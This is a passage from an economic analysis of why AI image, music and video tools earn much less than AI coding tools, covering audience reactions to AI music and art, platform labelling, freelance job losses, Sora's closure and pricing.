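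Spending data are less encouraging. Business spending on AI for marketing grew 1.8-fold, the slowest growth among the five departments for which SaaStr gives a rate. AI spending grew 4.3-fold for customer support and 3.6-fold for sales. But the price of generated images has been falling, so companies may be ordering far more of them without spending much more, which would be consistent with a price elasticity of about one.

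Making an advertisement also often costs much less than showing it. If a company spends $10,000 to produce a campaign and $90,000 on air time and web space, halving the production cost makes the campaign only 5% cheaper. At an elasticity of 1.5, the company would run about 8% more campaigns. It might also make more versions of each one, but viewers have limited attention, so later versions would probably add less.

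Demand for product photographs is also limited. A shop with 2,000 products may want ten pictures of each instead of three, but it has little use for 100. Game studios can use more art, since a larger world needs more scenery and art can be a large part of a game's budget. But any number of people can play the same finished game, and it competes for their time with every other game, including old ones.

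Even if demand for commissioned art were as elastic as demand for code, cheaper production would add far less to spending on art than to spending on software. At an elasticity of 1.5, halving the cost of graphic design would add about $5.8 billion to the $14.0 billion that US employers pay graphic designers. Halving the cost of software would add more than $100 billion to the $250 billion they pay developers.

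## Whether audiences will pay for machine-made art and music

Making art cheaply does little for sales if people won't buy it, and some people reject art because a machine made it. A song may appeal to listeners partly because the singer wrote it after a divorce. When experts expose a painting as a forgery, its price collapses even though it looks the same. Software buyers seldom care about the origin of code in this way. A bakery owner cares whether the ordering program orders the right amount of flour, and perhaps who will repair it, but not what was happening in the programmer's life when it was written.

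People who make this argument often combine three separate claims, which are that audiences can recognise machine-made work, that they like it less when they know its origin, and that they pay less for it. Any of these can be true without the others. A listener may fail to recognise a generated song, like it less after finding out, and still pay the same monthly fee to the service that played it.

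### Whether people can tell

Deezer commissioned the most widely reported test. In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos had 9,000 adults in eight countries listen to three tracks and say which were made entirely by AI. Two were, and Wendel reports that 97% of the listeners failed. But O'Brien, an editor at the technology site The Verge, points out that anyone who got a single track wrong counted as failing.

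A listener who tossed a coin for each track would label all three correctly 12.5% of the time. Only 3% of the listeners tested did so, so something about these tracks probably misled them. All three were rock, and the human one came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). The result is better evidence about these three tracks than about music in general.

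*Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) used more songs and a fairer method. It paired songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno, and analysed the answers of 308 listeners who each heard four pairs. When the pairs were random, listeners who picked one song as AI-made were right 53% of the time, statistically no better than guessing. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66% of the time, or 75% if the songs had lyrics. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did those who already knew about AI music.

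Those percentages exclude the 43% of answers in which the listener thought both songs were AI, thought neither was, or couldn't tell. If these count as misses, only about a third of all answers identified the AI song. The AI songs date from February 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably harder to spot. Longreads' *AI is coming for music too* (2025) describes an informal quiz at MIT Technology Review in which journalists did no better. They averaged 46% across 12 genres and were wrong more often than right in a few of them, especially instrumental ones.

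People do slightly better with pictures. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyses a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in late 2024, in which 11,123 people tried to tell which of 50 pictures were AI-generated; 26 were. The median respondent got 30 right (60%), compared with the 25 expected from guessing. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, so they were presumably better than most AI-generated pictures.

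### Whether people like it less when they know

If most people can't recognise AI work, they can avoid it only when somebody labels it. Researchers measure a label's effect by putting different labels on the same work, so any difference in ratings has to come from what people believe about the work. In several experiments that Chen and colleagues review, people liked the same paintings less, and thought they were worth less, when the label said AI had made them than when it said a human had.

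The results for music are more mixed. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025) had 178 listeners each rate 18 instrumental tracks from a set of 76, all AI-generated, on a scale from one to five. They told one group that AI had composed the music, a second that it came from film soundtracks, and a third that some of it was human and some AI. The average rating was 3.18 in the soundtrack group, 2.88 in the AI group and 2.87 in the third.

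The AI label therefore lowered ratings by 0.3 points compared with the soundtrack label. Some of that may be due to the word "soundtrack", which implies professional film music as well as a human composer. Adjusting for listeners' personalities and general attitudes to AI reduced the difference to 0.21 points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.43), so it may be zero. The generator mattered more than the label. Tracks from Suno scored 0.59 points higher than tracks from a rival, Stable Audio, which suggests that a better model can more than make up for listeners' dislike of AI.

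When works are unlabelled, people tend to think a human made the ones they like. Of the 9,152 people in the picture test who judged their own favourite, 76.6% thought a person had made it, compared with 54.6% of other respondents judging the same pictures. Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so they may have taken beauty as a sign of a human artist, or they may have enjoyed a picture more once they had decided that a person made it.

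A low opinion of AI art did little to stop people from choosing it. Among the respondents who were most negative about AI art, 47% chose an AI picture as their favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive and the 52% expected from random choice. In every opinion group, between a third and two-fifths of respondents both chose an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it.

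Listeners can also prefer generated songs when they don't know the songs' origin. Figueiredo and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Grötschla and others, in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to similar ones by independent artists. People seem to dislike mainly the idea of AI art, though generated work can be bad too.

### Whether people pay less

There is much less evidence about what audiences will pay for than about what they like. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of survey respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-generated work. They didn't have to spend any money to say so, and the percentage doesn't show how much more they would pay. If a generated print sells for $10, the 72.9% includes people who would pay $10.10 for a human-made one as well as people who would pay $500.

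Bids are more informative than opinions because a careless bid can cost the bidder money. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, had 117 people rate writing by four unnamed language models and bid for access to them. In this kind of auction, the bidder names the most she would pay, and a price is then drawn at random. If the price is no higher than her bid, she buys at that price. Otherwise she gets nothing. If access is worth $4 to her, bidding $6 could make her pay $5, and bidding $2 could make her miss a chance to buy at $3, so her best bid is $4.

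Karim found no statistically significant link between how attractive the writing was to people and how much they bid. AI wrote all of the text, and a study of 117 people could easily miss a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a song rated 10% lower will earn 10% less.

Streaming subscribers pay a flat fee, so they can skip an AI song but can't pay less for it. In Deezer's survey, 40% of streaming users said they would skip a fully AI-generated song without listening, and 45% wanted to filter such songs out. But 66% said they would listen to one at least once, out of curiosity. Since 40% and 66% add up to more than 100%, some users must have said both that they would skip AI music and that they would try it.

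Dislike of AI has only a small effect on ratings, but it could still drive away most of a generated song's audience. If the number of listeners depends on a song's quality raised to the tenth power, as in the earlier illustration of superstar markets, a song that people like 9% less will lose nearly two-thirds of its listeners. The 9% is the gap between the AI and soundtrack groups, which is only a very rough measure of quality.

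### AI acts that found an audience

A few AI acts have reached large audiences or high chart positions. The Velvet Sundown gained around a million monthly listeners on Spotify before people learned it was an AI band, according to The Jerusalem Post. A monthly listener may have played only one song. If each played three, at half a cent a play, the band would earn $15,000 a month. Whoever made the songs could have used a Suno subscription costing at most $30, so nearly all the money from a hit goes to the person who releases it.

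Breaking Rust, a virtual country singer, topped a Billboard chart of country download sales in 2025 with "Walk My Walk". But ArtistDirect's *Major Record Labels Push Global Chart Rules to Exclude Unlicensed AI Music* (2026) notes that a song needs only about a thousand sales to appear on that chart, which would bring in about $1,000 at $1 a download.

The strongest case comes from Australia, where a producer made a version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI vocals and drums. By late August 2026 it had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 of the industry's chart of Australian singles, peaking at number two, according to *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, an Associated Press story on Rock 102's site. It was still fourth after weeks of public argument, so many listeners either didn't know about the AI or didn't mind. But the track had a human producer, and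 people had loved the song since 1989, so its success is good evidence that listeners will accept a synthetic voice but much weaker evidence that they want songs with no human author.

### How platforms label, demote and ban AI music

Most large music services now treat AI music differently from other music. The table draws on *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026), *Apple Music’s Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) and, for Bandcamp, Woodbridge and O'Hare.

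| Service | Main rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Spotify | Labels AI artist identities and leaves them out of recommendations, but pays normal royalties on legitimate streams |
| Apple Music | Requires suppliers to declare songs with a material AI contribution, and labels them "Made With AI" |
| Deezer | Detects AI tracks with its own software, labels them, keeps them out of recommendations and lets listeners hide them |
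| Tidal | Detects AI tracks with software and pays nothing for fully generated ones |
| Bandcamp | Bans AI music |

Australia's record industry announced that from the end of August 2026 a track would qualify for its charts only if humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and main instruments. The three major record companies want charts worldwide to accept only tracks that are made mainly by humans, use no unlicensed AI tools and involve no streaming fraud. These companies compete with AI music, so their proposal is poor evidence of what listeners want.

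Spotify's "AI Persona" badge, introduced in September 2026, marks profiles whose artist appears not to exist. Spotify says the badge does not depend on how the music was made, so a real person who releases generated songs under her own name and photograph doesn't get one. Spotify also says that profiles it has verified as human account for more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. This fits the idea that fans want a person to follow, though listeners can only search for artists they have already heard of.

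Labels on music are accurate only if the information behind them is. Nearly 40% of new music releases were AI-generated or AI-assisted, and submitters described about a third of those as human-made, according to *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* (Kielty, 2026). Of every 100 releases, about 73 are therefore submitted as human-made, and about 13 of those involve AI. Some of the 13 may have a human singer and only a little help from software, which would make the description fair. But artists who expect a label to drive away listeners have a reason not to ask for one.

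Demotion makes it hard to tell what audiences would choose. A track that Deezer never recommends will get few plays even from people who have no objection to it. Apple Music is a better test because, according to Houghton, its controls apply mostly before a track enters the catalogue. Fully AI-generated tracks reportedly get less than 0.5% of listening there too, despite making up about a third of monthly uploads, so demotion is probably not the main reason few people listen to AI music.

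Suppose all the rules and dislike holding back AI music disappeared, and AI songs took a tenth of the $31.7 billion that recorded music earns in a year. If toolmakers received a tenth of that, they would earn about $317 million, roughly what Suno was already earning in early 2026. Even all recorded music revenue is less than the $34.0 billion a year that companies were spending on coding tools by September 2026. Listeners' attitudes may determine whether AI musicians can make a living, but they can't explain much of the gap in sales between coding and music tools.

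### Who pays for song generators

Suno gets its money from people who make songs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Suno raises at a $5.4bn valuation*, writes that it sells to a mass audience "rather than a niche of producers". Little is known about why these customers make songs, beyond Suno's own account that most of the songs are personal. Its monthly download limits are consistent with that account, since they would be risky if most subscribers were releasing music in bulk.

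Suno also trains its models to please the person who makes the song. It generates two versions of every song and learns from signs of which one the user preferred, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch* (2026). A user who has written a verse about her dog may love the version that pronounces the dog's name correctly, but strangers don't have that reason to listen. A model can therefore get better at satisfying its customers without producing more hits.

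Authorship may even help here. A husband who gives his wife a song about their first flat is giving her something he thought of and chose, whoever or whatever sang it. The same recording by an unknown virtual artist would mean nothing to her. But such a gift is partly a sign of effort, so it may seem less special once people know it takes two minutes to make.

Suno's revenue from a hobbyist depends on how long she subscribes. The average subscriber pays about $12.50 a month. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscription lasts 20 months and brings in $250. If 20% cancel, it lasts five months and brings in $62.50, and Suno must sign up 400,000 new subscribers a month to stay at two million.

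Subscriber counts alone can't show which case is closer to the truth. News reports gave Suno about two million paying subscribers in both February and June 2026. Either new customers did little more than replace those who left, or the June report repeated an old figure. Revenue had been growing quickly before that, with the February run rate at twice the roughly $150 million Suno reported for all of 2025.

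Even a large hobby market can be small compared with the market for business software. Suno would need about 227 million subscribers paying $150 a year each to match business spending on coding tools. Only a little over 100 million people had tried it by June 2026, and if all of them had paid that price, Suno would have taken in about $15 billion a year. Charging more would be hard, since hobbyists earn nothing from their songs.

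Investors expect more revenue than Suno's current hobbyist users can provide. They valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026, 18 times its annualized revenue in February. Suno says its latest models, developed with Warner Music and other partners, are a foundation for new products for artists and fans. If those products let people make music with a singer they already love, Suno could sell some of the human connection that generated songs lack. No one knows yet whether fans will pay much extra for that.

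### Pictures and music with no known author

Few people know who composed the music in a hotel lobby, took the stock photograph on a dentist's website or drew the fruit on a juice carton. If creative tools sell less because people dislike AI authorship, that dislike should matter much less for work like this. AI labels should have little effect on how people rate it, and businesses should spend freely on tools that make it.

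The evidence from ratings only partly supports this. Stammer and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Shank and others in which an AI label lowered ratings of classical music but not of electronic music, where listeners may not expect a human touch. Stammer and colleagues' own experiment found no difference between genres, but it used only about five tracks in each of 15 subgenres and could have missed one. All the tracks were instrumentals without a named artist, and the AI group still gave lower ratings than the soundtrack group. However, the researchers had drawn attention to the composer, which doesn't happen when music plays in a hotel lobby. Several listeners commented that AI music would work well as background for studying or relaxing.

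Most people who buy video games couldn't name the artists either. Even so, Steam, the largest shop for computer games, has rules on disclosing the use of AI, which it revised in January 2026. At least some players must care whether a person made the art, or Steam thinks they do. Advertisers may have a similar worry, because customers who don't care who photographed a burger may still wonder what else about it is fake if they notice that the image is AI-generated.

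Spending is clearer evidence. Marketing departments buy a lot of anonymous work, yet in September 2026 businesses were spending less than 4% as much on AI for marketing as on AI for coding. Low spending on tools doesn't rule out heavy use of generated pictures, though. Sales records from stock-picture sites would be a more direct test, because they show what buyers choose when human and AI pictures are sold together at known prices.

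Even a strong dislike of AI would not explain most of the gap. If that dislike halves what businesses spend on design and creator tools, then without it the middle estimate of that spending would rise from $2.6 billion to $5.2 billion a year. Businesses would still spend 6.5 times as much on tools for code.

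## Who is replaced, who buys the tool and who keeps the saving

When a client uses an AI generator instead of commissioning an artist, the client keeps most of the fee, and the company selling the generator may get almost none of it. Artists can therefore lose a lot of income even when spending on creative tools is low.

### A $200 illustration and a five-cent picture

Suppose a tea shop used to pay an illustrator $200 for a picture on its menu and now pays an image generator's seller $0.05. The illustrator loses $200, the seller gains five cents and the shop keeps the other $199.95. If buyers replaced a million commissions this way, illustrators would lose $200 million and sellers would take in $50,000, which is less than the average American graphic designer earns in a year.

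The $200 fee would pay for less than half a day of an illustrator's work at typical UK rates. Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026) puts the typical day rate at £350, based on a survey of about 400 illustrators.

The shop's owner is $199.95 better off only if she likes both pictures equally. If the illustrator's picture was worth $250 to her and the generated one is worth $120, her consumer surplus rises from $50 to $119.95, a gain of about $70. The illustrator loses $200 but gains a few free hours. Unless those hours are worth at least $130 to the illustrator, she, the owner and the seller are worse off in total.

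Most generated pictures probably don't replace an artist. A restaurant owner who would pay at most $20 for a menu picture would never have hired an illustrator, so the billions of images people generate are a poor measure of how much work artists have lost.

Coding agents can also leave nearly all of the saving with the buyer. If an agent does a $1,000 programming job for $20, its seller gets 2% of what the programmer would have charged, which is still 80 times the 0.025% that the image seller gets. These prices are invented, but they illustrate that a seller's revenue depends on how far competition pushes prices down, as well as on how much work the tool replaces.

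### Freelance markets after ChatGPT and Midjourney

Freelance websites are a good place to look for early losses, because a client can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anybody. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) tracked job posts on a large site before and after the release of ChatGPT and the main image generators. They compared work that AI could do with work that depends on manual skills, so that they would not mistake a general slump on the site for an effect of AI.

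Freelance job posts for image creation fell by 17% relative to posts for manual work, while those for software and web development fell by 21% and those for writing by 30%. The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs* describes the 1.4 million posts studied, which date from July 2021 to July 2023.

Freelance programmers lost at least as large a share of their work as designers did, and they lost it before coding tools earned much money. Their former clients could use ChatGPT for free or for $20 a month, and businesses still spent only $550 million on coding tools in 2024. This is evidence against the idea that AI earns more in programming simply because coding tools help workers while creative tools replace them.

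Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found smaller losses among about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest freelancing sites. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, freelancers in design, image editing and art got 2.1% fewer jobs a month than those in less affected occupations, and earned 5.2% less. The average freelancer in the data made about $200 a month on the site, so a 5.2% loss is about $10 a month. Freelancers with the best records did no better than the rest.

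The results differ partly because one study counts job posts and the other follows individual freelancers. Hui and colleagues also only had data on people with profiles still active in April 2023, so anyone who had given up and left is missing. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of freelancers in Kenya, points out that other researchers found less disruption to image work. The size of the early effect on artists is therefore uncertain, and all of these data come from before image generators became much better.

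*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Upwork, gives more recent figures. The table shows how the mix of Upwork job posts changed over a year, alongside what people discuss with ChatGPT.

| Type of work | Share of Upwork posts, first half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Share of ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile app development | 5.5% | 7.8% | 0.2% |
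| Video and animation | 8.6% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Graphic and presentation design | 10.6% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Art and illustration | 1.2% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| Content writing | 1.8% | 1.3% | 14.5% |

Web development lost more share than any other category, about two percentage points. Creative work and programming thus both include winners and losers. People ask ChatGPT for illustrations and articles far more often than they post such jobs on Upwork, and both categories lost share, which suggests that some clients now do the work themselves. But Chin and colleagues don't claim to show cause and effect, and 20 of the 63 categories they examined over a longer period did not fit the pattern. (Both companies would also benefit if businesses believed that AI and freelancers go well together.)

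Artists can also lose viewers' attention even if they keep their clients. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art, after the launch of a prominent image generator. Illustrators who did not adopt AI as a main tool posted less, and viewers bookmarked illustrations less often. The decline was steeper among those who drew characters that AI users also favoured, such as Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected, probably because a comic's characters must look consistent from panel to panel. Losing attention may lead to fewer commissions for an illustrator later, but it brings no revenue to the companies that make AI tools.

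### Lost commissions and stock pictures

In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by the UK's Association of Illustrators, 46% said they had lost work because a client chose AI. More than half said their income had fallen over the previous 12 months, according to Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*. The association also blamed a weak economy and long-running pressure on creative budgets, according to 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业 英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026).

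PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar survey of about 600 members of the UK's Association of Photographers, in which 58% had lost work to AI, yet their reported income was up 10% on the year. These surveys count an illustrator who lost one small job the same as one who lost half her clients, and people with a grievance may be more likely to reply. The results are good evidence that clients are switching to AI, but weak evidence of how much money has moved.

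Sales of stock photographs are a firmer measure. Getty Images, one of the largest sellers, had revenue of $229.1 million in the second quarter of 2026, down 2.5% from a year earlier, according to StockStory's *Getty Images (NYSE:GETY) Misses Q2 CY2026 Revenue Estimates, Stock Drops 15.2%* (2026). Sales through iStock, its cheaper online shop, and sales to agencies were weak, while sales to large businesses grew. This is consistent with buyers of simple, cheap pictures switching to generators first.

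In October Getty filed for bankruptcy protection under a plan to cut more than $500 million of debt (Rijo, 2026, *Getty Images files Chapter 11 to cut more than $500m of debt*). Its revenue had fallen by only about $6 million a quarter, so image generators were probably not the main cause. *ストックフォト最大手、Getty Imagesが米連邦破産法11条の適用申請へ 非上場化で再建目指す* (久遠, 2026) attributes the cash shortage to more than $100 million in costs from a failed merger with Shutterstock, Getty's main rival, and also mentions lower demand because of AI and changes in online search.

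Getty's managers said AI was affecting how they win customers through search engines, according to StockStory's *The Top 5 Analyst Questions From Getty Images’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). Getty may therefore have lost some buyers because they never reached its site, rather than because they generated a picture.

### Jobs in creative fields and in programming

US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, according to *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026). Film and television lost more than 100,000 of them, nearly a third of that industry's jobs. But Hollywood companies were also merging and moving production abroad, and audiences were spending more time on social media.

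Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence may be that every part of the digital arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment grew. The same pattern would appear if viewers were leaving film and television for social media, since a video app is a closer substitute for a drama series than for a concert.

Data on pay are less gloomy, though older. Makridis finds in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* that earnings grew about as fast through 2024 in the artistic occupations most exposed to language models as in the least exposed. Working hours rose, though some exposed occupations had weaker job growth in 2023. The exposure scores estimate how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with, so they are a poor guide to the effect of image generators. Average pay can also hold up when the lowest-paid workers leave.

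In programming, beginners seem to have suffered most. Raymond and Dillon found that firms adopting Copilot cut technical hiring, mainly for junior coding jobs. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) describes payroll research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell relative to that of older colleagues, while employment of experienced workers was broadly stable.

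Beginners in illustration may face the same problem as junior programmers. In *Is AI Killing Illustration?*, the illustrator Hohnstadt argues that clients with low budgets are moving to free AI, and that newcomers used to build their portfolios on these clients' small jobs. If so, both professions are losing their entry-level work. But a software company that hires fewer juniors still employs senior programmers who can run several agents at once, while a shop that stops hiring its illustrator may have nobody left who needs a professional tool.

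### How much of the lost income reaches toolmakers

Stevens also estimated how much companies spend on AI for every dollar they stop spending on freelancers. The data come from Ramp, the business-expenses company where he works, and cover thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025. Firms that had relied most on freelance sites added three cents of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut. The next most reliant group added 30 cents. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

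The estimate covers all freelance work, including programming, and excludes spending on other AI companies, such as Midjourney. Spending by the heaviest users of freelancers was also already unusual before ChatGPT. Even so, the estimate is rare evidence of individual firms moving money from workers to tools.

Combining it with Politano's figures gives a rough idea of the sums involved. If AI caused a tenth of the 200,000 job losses and the average job paid $70,000, creative workers lost $1.4 billion a year. Toolmakers would receive three to 30 cents of each dollar lost, or between $42 million and $420 million. Even the higher figure is about 1% of what businesses were spending on coding tools by September 2026.

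Replacing freelancers explains little of companies' overall spending on AI. In Ramp's data, freelance sites' share of company spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, a drop of 0.52 percentage points. OpenAI and Anthropic's share rose from zero to 2.85%. If companies spent 30 cents on AI for every dollar they cut from freelancers, that would account for about 0.16 of those 2.85 points, or 5%. The rest must have paid mainly for other work, much of it probably done by employees using AI.

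### Clients and users

A programmer who persuades her employer to buy a $200 subscription can get more done, keeps her salary and may have less dull work to do. She knows what the tool is good for and sees the results herself. This helps explain why programmers so often bring tools into their companies before management has chosen one. Her incentive could change if agents threatened her job, but until then she promotes the tool without the toolmaker paying her.

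An illustrator who shows her client how well a generator works may lose the client. Three things can happen to her $200 fee when generators appear:

- She uses a generator herself, finishes in half the time and still charges $200, so she keeps the saving.
- Her client learns how long the job now takes and offers $120, so the client keeps $80.
- The client generates the picture and pays her nothing.

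The toolmaker often earns the most when the professional stays in business. If she pays $30 a month for a generator and completes 20 commissions in that time, the toolmaker earns $1.50 per commission, 30 times the five cents it would get from a client who generates one picture. A toolmaker can therefore lose revenue when its product gets good enough that clients no longer need the professional who subscribes to it.

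Creative professionals use the tools heavily but seem to keep little of the saving. May (2026), in *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*, reports a survey of 1,033 creatives by Envato, which sells stock media and design templates. Of those surveyed, 58% used AI every day, but only one in four reported any financial benefit. More than half did not tell their clients they used AI, which would make sense if clients would ask for a discount once they knew.

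*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) describes the same bind among 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Of the 11 in design and media, ten used AI and seven said it was replacing human work. Mostafizur Rahman, a graphic designer and video editor, said AI now took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. Competing designers can all buy the same tool, so designers will probably have to pass much of that saving on to clients.

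Others use the tools reluctantly or refuse to use them. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) found that most of the artists studied strongly opposed generative AI and that clients, bosses and peers were pressing them to use it. People who use a tool under pressure are unlikely to choose the most expensive plan or recommend it to friends.

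Some clients generate a picture and then hire an artist. In the Association of Illustrators' survey, more than 60% of respondents had received a brief or a mood board made with AI, and 36% had taken a job copying AI-generated art. The client's tool partly complements these artists' work, because it produces a rough idea that somebody still has to draw properly.

Work involving AI can pay well, but the evidence is mostly about jobs other than tidying up generated pictures. Chin and colleagues found that fixed-price budgets on Upwork were about 52% higher for AI-related posts than for other posts of the same type and month. The most common task in the AI-related posts was building chatbots and machine-learning models.

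Clients can sometimes replace programmers too, since coding agents now let people without programming skills build simple software. A dentist who builds her own booking page has replaced a freelancer, as the tea shop did. The fall in web development's share on Upwork may be an early sign of this. But large companies account for much of the spending on coding tools, and they still employ programmers to choose, run and check them.

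### When a cheap model is good enough

How much a buyer will pay for a better model depends on what a mistake costs:

cost of a task = price + chance of failure × cost of a failure

Suppose a cheap model costs $1 a task and fails 20% of the time, while the best model costs $10 a task and fails 5% of the time.

| Cost of a failure | Total with the cheap model | Total with the best model |
|---|---|---|
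| 5 cents | $1.01 | $10.00 |
| $60 | $13 | $13 |
| $500 | $101 | $35 |

Someone making a birthday card loses only a few seconds if a picture is bad, so she should use the cheap model. A company that could lose $500 to a software bug should pay ten times as much for the best one. But if the cheap model improved until it failed only 6% of the time, the best model would be worth its price only when a failure cost more than $900, and the company should use the cheap one too.

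Li and Moore report that buyers use fast, cheap models for product thumbnails and pay for better ones for advertising campaigns and logos. In a survey by fal and the testing company Artificial Analysis, 58% of organisations said cost was their main consideration in choosing where to run their image and video models.

fal's business customers use a median of 14 models, which Li and Moore attribute mainly to specialisation. One model may generate a picture, another remove the background and a third enlarge it. They also say that companies choose open-source media models because they can adapt them to a brand, not because they are cheaper. The median is therefore weaker evidence of price competition than it seems. Still, a company already set up to use 14 models can replace an expensive one fairly easily, which limits what any seller can charge.

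Spending on language models is much more concentrated. Li and Moore cite a survey in which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic received 89% of what large companies spent on them. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 19% of use and 4% of spending, which implies that buyers pay about 5.6 times as much per unit of use for closed models. This fits the idea that programmers pay more to avoid failures, since code is a large part of language-model work, but the figures cover all kinds of work.

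Bundling lowers the price of pictures further, often to zero, and hides some creative revenue. Art and illustration made up 5.9% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled. If ChatGPT's 50 million paying consumers each spend $20 a month and 5.9% of that counts as payment for art, creative revenue rises by about $0.7 billion a year. Adding this to the earlier middle estimate of $4.8 billion would lower the ratio of coding to creative spending from about seven to about six. The adjustment is crude, since few people subscribe to ChatGPT mainly for its pictures, and a conversation about art may not produce a picture.

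### The rise and closure of Sora

OpenAI's video generator Sora shows that a creative product can attract a huge audience and still be a poor business. OpenAI introduced the model in early 2024. In September 2025 it released a new version, along with an app that let people put themselves into short videos and share them. OpenAI said the new version "may be the GPT-3.5 moment for video", a reference to the model behind the first ChatGPT. The app topped Apple's download chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). By January 2026 downloads had fallen 45%.

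On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Outlook Respawn, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the app cost about $1 million a day to run, or $1.30 a clip, and that the number of active users had halved. At that rate, someone who made five clips a day would cost OpenAI $195 a month, nearly ten times the price of a $20 subscription.

Advertising might have paid for popular clips. At an assumed rate of $5 per thousand views, a clip would need 260 views to cover its $1.30 cost. A clip with a million views would pay for thousands of others, but most home-made videos interest only the maker and a few friends.

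Sora's revenue is uncertain. Quartz, relaying a New York Times report, calls Sora a "revenue-free video app". Noqta, a technology website, puts revenue at roughly $500,000 a month, but it also puts costs at $15 million a day, 15 times the Journal's figure, so its numbers deserve little trust. Even if its revenue figure is right, Sora earned less than 2% of the running costs the Journal reported.

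The closure also ended a partnership with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026), OpenAI would have paid for the licence entirely in stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, rather than in cash.

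OpenAI was short of computing power, and Axios reports that it was giving priority to products for businesses. Chips used to make free videos could not run coding agents for paying companies. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* says that video attracted fewer paying subscribers than business and coding products did. Keeping Sora therefore cost OpenAI the revenue it could have earned elsewhere, as well as the $1 million a day.

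Sora's failure, though, is better evidence about free entertainment than about video generation in general. People will pay for generated video they can use in their work. Kling, which sells its videos to people who make advertisements and films as well as to hobbyists, more than doubled its revenue during 2025.

### Could the price of coding fall too?

The prices of coding tools could fall as those of image generators did. Open-source models have become much cheaper, and Anthropic reports in its prospectus that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by 40%. Agents often let a programmer switch models with a single setting, so a sensible company will use a cheaper model for routine bugs if it fixes them as reliably as an expensive one.

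So far, spending has moved towards the leading laboratories. Menlo Ventures estimates that their share of business spending on AI deployment rose from 50% to 69% in a year. Spending on their coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI now receive 86% of what businesses pay for direct access to models, and Google's share has fallen from 21% to 9%. But two strong rivals can still start a price war.

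Sellers can lower prices without losing revenue if customers buy enough more. If the price of a task falls by 40%, revenue stays the same when customers order 1.67 times as many tasks. On OpenRouter, agent traffic grew 37-fold between February and the autumn of 2026, though part of that growth probably came from agents using more tokens on each task.

High revenue also doesn't guarantee a profit. Menlo says that AI earned $1.70 of revenue in 2026 for every dollar spent on developing models, but that figure excludes the cost of running them. If running costs take 60% of revenue, only $0.68 remains to cover each dollar of development. Sellers break even only if running costs are no more than about 41% of revenue. Current prices could therefore be too low to last, in which case sellers would have to raise them or find cheaper ways to run their models.

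Prices are most likely to fall for routine code, where cheap models will soon fail about as rarely as the best ones. But while designing a birthday card doesn't get harder from year to year, companies keep giving coding agents harder jobs as the models improve, and the best model can still be worth a large premium on those jobs.

If coding tools became 80% cheaper and companies bought no more of them than they do now, annual spending on them would fall from $34.0 billion to $6.8 billion. That would still be 2.6 times what businesses spend on design and creator tools, for which the middle estimate is $2.6 billion.

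## Copyright, licensing and opposition from creative workers

The sixth explanation for the sales gap is that lawsuits, licence fees and hostile artists hold creative tools back. Copyright, which lets an author stop other people from copying a work, raises two separate questions. Buyers may want to know whether they will own what a generator makes, and AI companies need to know whether they may train models on protected works without permission. A court could decide that Suno trained its models lawfully, and Suno's customers might still own no copyright in their songs.

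### Who owns a generated picture or song

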